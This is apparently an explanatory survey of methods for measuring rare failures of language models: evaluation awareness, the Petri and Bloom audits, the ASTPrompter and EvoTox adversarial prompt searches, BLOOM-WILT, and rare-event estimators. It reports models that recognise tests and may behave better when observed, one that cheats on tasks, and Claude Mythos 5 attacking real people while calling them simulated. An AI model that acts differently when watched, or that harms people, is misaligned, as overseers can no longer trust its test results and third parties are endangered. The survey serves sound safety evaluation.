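A car's controller drives the same way in simulation as on a real road if its inputs are the same. A language model, however, can detect that a conversation looks artificial and behave better as a result. The elicitation rate would then measure how the model behaves in tests, when the tester wants to know how it behaves in use.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from its tests of models before their release. A Chinese news article about it, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

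Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model recognises 96 out of 100 tests and behaves perfectly in them, but believes the other four are real conversations and fails in two of them. Its measured failure rate is 2%, but its rate in conversations it believes are real is 50%. The 96% figure doesn't show that this happens, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even if it reaches that conclusion, it may not change its behaviour.

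There is less evidence about how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which covered the model's internal activity as well as its words. The audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for evaluation awareness.

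Bloom's judge can score how openly each model voices suspicion, and a tester can drop the transcripts with high scores. When Gupta and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias in its own favour, they dropped these transcripts and others that were unrealistic or otherwise invalid, and the measured rate of bias rose slightly. This filtering works less well as models become more suspicious. If a tester dropped every run in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be being tested, only four in 100 would remain, and those four might be unusual in other ways. A judge that reads only the transcript also cannot detect suspicion that the model does not express. The delusional sycophancy test is especially exposed to this problem because it was run with reasoning switched off, and models often voice such suspicion in their reasoning.

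In Bloom's four tests, suspicion of being tested recurred in only four models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4. The three Claude models had rates near zero for delusional sycophancy and sabotage, and suspicion might explain part of these good results. But suspicion can't be sufficient for low rates, since Grok 4's ranged from 0.43 to 0.70.

The other main remedy is to make tests more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that makes the auditor revise any implausible message before the tested model sees it. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47%. Anthropic developed them by looking at what models said about being tested, and has no firm evidence yet of how much they reduce unspoken awareness. The changes also led some models to take fewer drastic actions on their own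 initiative, apparently because the opportunities had become too inconspicuous for the models to notice. A more realistic test can therefore lower the measured rate for reasons unrelated to better behaviour.

Some clues are unavoidable because the situation being tested requires them. For example, a test of whether a model will leak confidential files has to give it confidential files. Other clues, such as inconsistent replies from simulated tools, are easier to avoid by using real materials. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. When audits were compared with real interactions, the share of audits judged the more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the tested models cheated on their tasks didn't change significantly, which is mildly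 reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* goes further by testing models inside coding products that people use, such as Claude Code.

A failure still counts if the model suspected it was being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, during a UK AISI security test, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. When a model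 suspects a test, a high elicitation rate is therefore still informative, but a low one is much harder to interpret.

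## How is the search for language-model failures kept to likely text?

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable failure, so it needs a probability for each disturbance. Car testers have to build a model of these probabilities from assumptions about pedestrians and sensors, but language-model testers can use a language model instead. It assigns a probability to any text, including the messages that a search program writes to provoke a failure.

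A search that ignores likelihood can return strings that no user would type. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, give several reasons to look for failures triggered by likely text: ordinary users are more likely to come across them by accident, filters that block strange-looking input don't catch them, and they make better training examples of what to avoid. But an attacker can paste in a string that nobody would write by chance, so a search limited to likely text is a better test for accidents than for attacks.

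### Perplexity

The usual measure of how likely a text is is perplexity. A language model processes text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one a probability based on the text before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 3.2. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity is more likely under the model.

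Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can rank texts differently from the total likelihood that AST maximises. A 10-token message with a perplexity of 20 has a total probability of about 10⁻¹³, while a 50-token message with a perplexity of 10 has a total probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. AST would rank the short message far higher, although the long one has the lower perplexity. Averaging stops the search from favouring very short messages, but it also means that low perplexity doesn't imply that anyone is likely to type that exact text.

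The result also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. A model trained on web pages measures how much a message resembles web text, which may differ from what people type into a chatbot. Hardy and colleagues found that prompts people wrote to provoke a chatbot had higher perplexity than text the tested model wrote. A strict limit on perplexity could therefore exclude messages that people have sent.

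### Likely inputs and likely replies

Most of the simulated controllers in earlier sections respond to the same disturbances in the same way every time. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one message can get a good reply 999 times and a bad one the next time. The overall failure rate depends on both probabilities:

P(failure) = sum over all inputs of P(input) × P(failing reply | input)

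Suppose one conversation in a million contains a certain odd message, and the model fails on it half the time. Another message appears in one conversation in a thousand, and the model fails on it once in 2,000 replies. Each adds one failure per two million conversations to the overall rate. But a tester who tries each message once has an even chance of seeing the first failure and will almost certainly miss the second.

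In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that testing only one reply per request can miss many harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

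Errors by the judge model could explain some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the tested model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, which matter more when failures are rarer.

### ASTPrompter

ASTPrompter applies AST's preference for likelihood to the input. It trains a language model, the adversary, to write text that leads the tested model to produce something unsafe. The tested models are base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Each test starts from a harmless Reddit conversation. The adversary adds a passage and the tested model continues it, for three turns.

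The adversary's reward at each turn is

α × U(reply) + ζ × U(input and reply together) + γ × log p(input) / length of input

U is the probability that a text is unsafe, according to the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The term for the combined text covers cases in which the input and reply are harmless separately but unsafe together. The last term is γ times the negative logarithm of the input's perplexity under the tested model. In training, the adversary writes two alternatives at each point, the program ranks them by reward, and an update makes the higher-ranked one more likely.

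The failure set covers all of Llama Guard's unsafe categories. In the main comparison, on Llama-3.1 8B, a reply counts as unsafe if U is above 0.5. The perplexities below are converted from the reported average logarithms.

| Source of the inputs | Perplexity of inputs | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39 | 39.0% |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to draw toxic text | 34 | 7.4% |
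| AdvPrompter, an earlier search program | 83 | 5.7% |
| Prompts written by people | 72 | 3.0% |
| Untuned model | 21 | 2.6% |

Hardy and colleagues summarise the results as a success rate 5.1 times higher, with inputs 2.1 times more likely. The two figures seem to come from different comparisons. ASTPrompter's success rate was 5.3 times that of the fine-tuned model, which came second, but the fine-tuned model's inputs were slightly more likely. The 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter. ASTPrompter's lead in success rate is large, though it comes from a single training run.

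They also say that their attack barely changes perplexity compared with ordinary text. But perplexity is measured per token, so small differences multiply over the length of an input. At a perplexity of 39 instead of 21, a 20-token input is about 160,000 times less probable.

In a further test, Hardy and colleagues trained adversaries from four models and tried each adversary on all four. Across the four tested models, the adversary made from Mistral 7B had average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76, while the one made from TinyLlama scored between 0.06 and 0.07. Because the results depended almost entirely on the adversary, they are a poor basis for comparing the safety of the tested models. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and Hardy and colleagues leave instruction-trained models to future work.

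### Trading likelihood for failures

The weight γ sets how strongly the adversary's reward penalizes unlikely text. At γ = 0.25, the setting in the table, multiplying an input's perplexity by 2.7 lowers the reward by 0.25. The change therefore raises the total reward only if the two unsafety terms together rise by more than 0.25.

Hardy and colleagues varied the weight γ from 0 to 1 and found that as it rose, the inputs steadily became more natural but produced fewer unsafe replies. In AST's original formulation, the penalty for ending a run without a failure is large enough to outweigh any gain in likelihood. ASTPrompter has no such penalty, so with a high enough γ the adversary scores best by writing ordinary text that never causes a failure. No value of γ is correct in general, and testing several values is more informative than testing one.

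Within each method's output, however, the inputs with lower perplexity succeeded more often. This is consistent with the trade-off, because the strangest inputs in a batch may be garbled text that doesn't elicit unsafe replies, while a search rewarded only for such replies may still push the whole batch towards unusual wording.

People can also judge naturalness directly. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTox, which has one language model repeatedly rephrase a prompt and keeps the version that draws the most toxic reply from a second model. Human raters found its prompts significantly more fluent than those of standard attacks. But even a perfectly fluent question can be one that almost nobody asks, so fluency doesn't guarantee likelihood.

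### One classifier or a description for each behaviour?

ASTPrompter and EvoTox each define failure with one broad classifier. EvoTox uses Google's Perspective to score text on six categories, such as insults, threats and profanity, then takes the average or maximum of the scores. A classifier like this takes little compute to run, gives the search a graded score, and applies the same standard to every tested model.

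However, the search can satisfy a broad definition in whatever way is easiest. Hardy and colleagues' adversaries kept producing text involving politics, sex and swearing. A designer worried about dangerous medical advice would learn little from such a run. Perspective's categories also don't cover a polite reply that encourages a delusion.

A separate description for each behaviour defines the target, but the tester then needs a judge that can apply each description reliably. The tester could also keep the classifier and count only one of its categories, but this works only if the classifier already has a category for the behaviour.

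### BLOOM-WILT

BLOOM-WILT (2026) starts from a one-sentence description of a behaviour. It keeps most of Bloom's procedure and changes only the stage in which the conversations take place, in two ways:

- **Revising the conversation.** The model that plays the user makes several attempts at each scenario. It sees how the judge scored earlier attempts and changes its strategy.
- **Tilting the replies.** The program shifts the tested model's choice of words towards the behaviour. A floor excludes any token that the unmodified model would consider too improbable.

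The developers tested four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight behaviours, including political bias, strategic deception and a harmless control behaviour. BLOOM-WILT scored higher than the baseline in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour. The table gives results for one combination, Qwen3.5-4B and encouragement of self-harm. The behaviour score is the judge's average rating as a percentage of the maximum. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the tokens in its replies.

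| Method | Behaviour score | Typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, one attempt | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| Bloom, best of several attempts | 51.0% | 27.5% |
| Revised conversations only | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Tilted replies only | 99.5% | 37.1% |
| Both (BLOOM-WILT) | 100% | 40.0% |

Tilting the replies accounts for nearly all of the gain. The unmodified model also assigns higher probability to the tokens in these replies than to those in the baseline's replies, so the method isn't succeeding by producing gibberish.

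Still, neither the 100% nor Bloom's own figures measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. BLOOM-WILT is even further from ordinary use than Bloom, because it makes repeated attempts and changes how the model chooses its words. The two Bloom rows show the effect of repeated attempts alone. Keeping the best attempt more than doubled the score for the same model.

The missing rate can't be determined from the token probabilities either. Suppose every token in a 100-token reply has a probability of 0.5, except one at a turning point, which has a probability of 0.0001. The geometric mean is 0.46, close to the 0.50 of a reply with no unlikely token, but the whole reply is 5,000 times less probable. The floor helps: BLOOM-WILT's least likely token had a probability of about 1.2%, compared with 0.002% for the best of several Bloom attempts. But even three tokens at 1.2% have a joint probability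 of about one in 580,000.

Weighting each reply by p(x)/q(x), as in importance sampling, would correct for the tilting only if the altered model could produce every failing reply that the original can. The floor rules some of those replies out, so an estimate made this way would be too low. BLOOM-WILT is better suited to producing realistic examples, which developers can study or use in training.

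### Estimating the rate of a described behaviour

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) cautions that finding one failure does not show how probable it is. Counting failures among ordinary replies gives an estimate, but for rare behaviours this is as slow as random simulation is for rare crashes. Several recent methods speed up this estimation for a fixed input.

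Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the tested model by shifting its internal activations, sample replies from it, and correct the count with importance weights. They mix the two models' probabilities so that the altered model can still produce every reply the original can. Their estimates matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also applied the method to sycophancy and hallucination in two small models. A judge model scored the replies for each trait, so the method estimates how often a described behaviour occurs under the model's normal sampling. The test used only 20 questions per trait. These were leading questions because the behaviours were too rare on typical ones to check the estimates.

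In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, but devote more of the sampling to replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose there are 100 partly written replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and 95 look harmless while 5 look suspicious. The program resamples so that each group has 50 replies and keeps its total weight. The harmless replies now share a weight of 0.95, or 0.019 each, and the suspicious ones share 0.05, or 0.001 each. If 8 of the suspicious replies and none of the harmless ones end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 8 × 0.001 = 0.008.

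The program groups replies by the model's internal activations. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method also works when designers revise their failure class. For example, if a designer decides that mirroring a delusion should count as a failure, a judge can rescore the same replies with the new description, and the estimate is still unbiased. By contrast, a proposal model built for the old description might almost never produce the newly included failures.

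Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, blend the tested model with a less safe version of it. They measure the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, then extend the trend to the unblended model. On Qwen 3 4B, this needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. They scored the method on how well it separated prompts that drew at least one failure in 100,000 replies from prompts that drew none, which tests the ranking of prompts more than the accuracy of each estimated rate. A commenter on their post points out that the estimate can be far too low if the less safe version fails in one way and the tested model mostly fails in another, because the trend then follows the wrong kind of failure.

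In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the research lab Transluce describes settling for a lower bound on the rate of a behaviour. A separate model proposes replies that show the behaviour, and the bound depends on the probability the tested model assigns to them. This gives a search a value to improve even when ordinary sampling would never show a failure. But the bound can be far below the true rate. If a behaviour has a probability of one in 1,000, spread evenly over 1,000 phrasings, a proposal model that produces only one phrasing gives a bound of only one in a million.

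### Checking the estimates

An estimate of a very rare event's probability is hard to check because checking it requires the sampling the method was meant to avoid. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that measuring a rate of one in a billion to within 10% would take about 100 billion ordinary replies. They therefore tested their method mainly on events whose probability they could compute another way, such as whether a particular token appears in the output.

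One method changes the model's weights to make a rare event common, then corrects the estimate for the change. For events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

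These are the rarest events for which any of these methods has a well-verified result, but an ordinary program can detect them. Yang and colleagues also trained on a smooth score related to each event, such as the probability of the target token. A description like "encourages a user's delusion" has no equally obvious score. The method's accuracy on token events therefore doesn't show how well it would estimate the rate of a behaviour that only a judge can recognise.

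### Which inputs count as ordinary?

The failure rate for one input can change greatly with its wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases generally kept the meaning and were not designed to get past the tested model's safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful replies rose from about one in a million to 19%. The true rise may be smaller, because an estimate near one in a million can miss failures and 19% was the highest of 25 results. Even a much smaller change would make the rate for a single wording a poor guide to how often the model fails in use.

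In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that input shows the behaviour. This differs from Bloom's elicitation rate, which is a share of transcripts from many scenarios. Jones, Tong and colleagues then fit a curve to the highest probabilities and extend it to predict the highest one expected in a larger set of inputs. When they used 900 inputs to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but can miss other wordings of the same content.

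Using real conversations is a more direct way to keep the text likely. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model and counting its failures. The inputs then appear about as often as they do in real use, so perplexity isn't needed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations to test four models, and fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage data. Among behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

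Replay uses ordinary sampling, so it can't measure the rarest failures. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had gone to one model without a failure, the true rate could still be about one in 430,000. Outside researchers lack access to private conversations, but OpenAI reports that replaying WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, also gave surprisingly accurate predictions. Agents that use tools remain the hardest to replay, because their behaviour depends on files and other systems that the replay has to imitate.

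A search can also look for categories of ordinary messages. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose readable descriptions of these categories, such as a language combined with a topic. Another model, trained on public conversations, writes realistic messages that fit each description, and a scoring model rates how badly the replies violate a stated principle. A filter removes messages that openly ask for bad behaviour. Across seven models and 12 principles, this method found violations with fewer messages than trying categories at random.

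The result is a readable description of a cause, much like the formulas that Corso and Kochenderfer's program produces for driving. As with those formulas, a tester can also use it to calculate a minimum overall failure rate, if they know what share of real messages falls into the category. Rahn and colleagues rank categories by average score, so the tester would first have to decide which scores count as failures.
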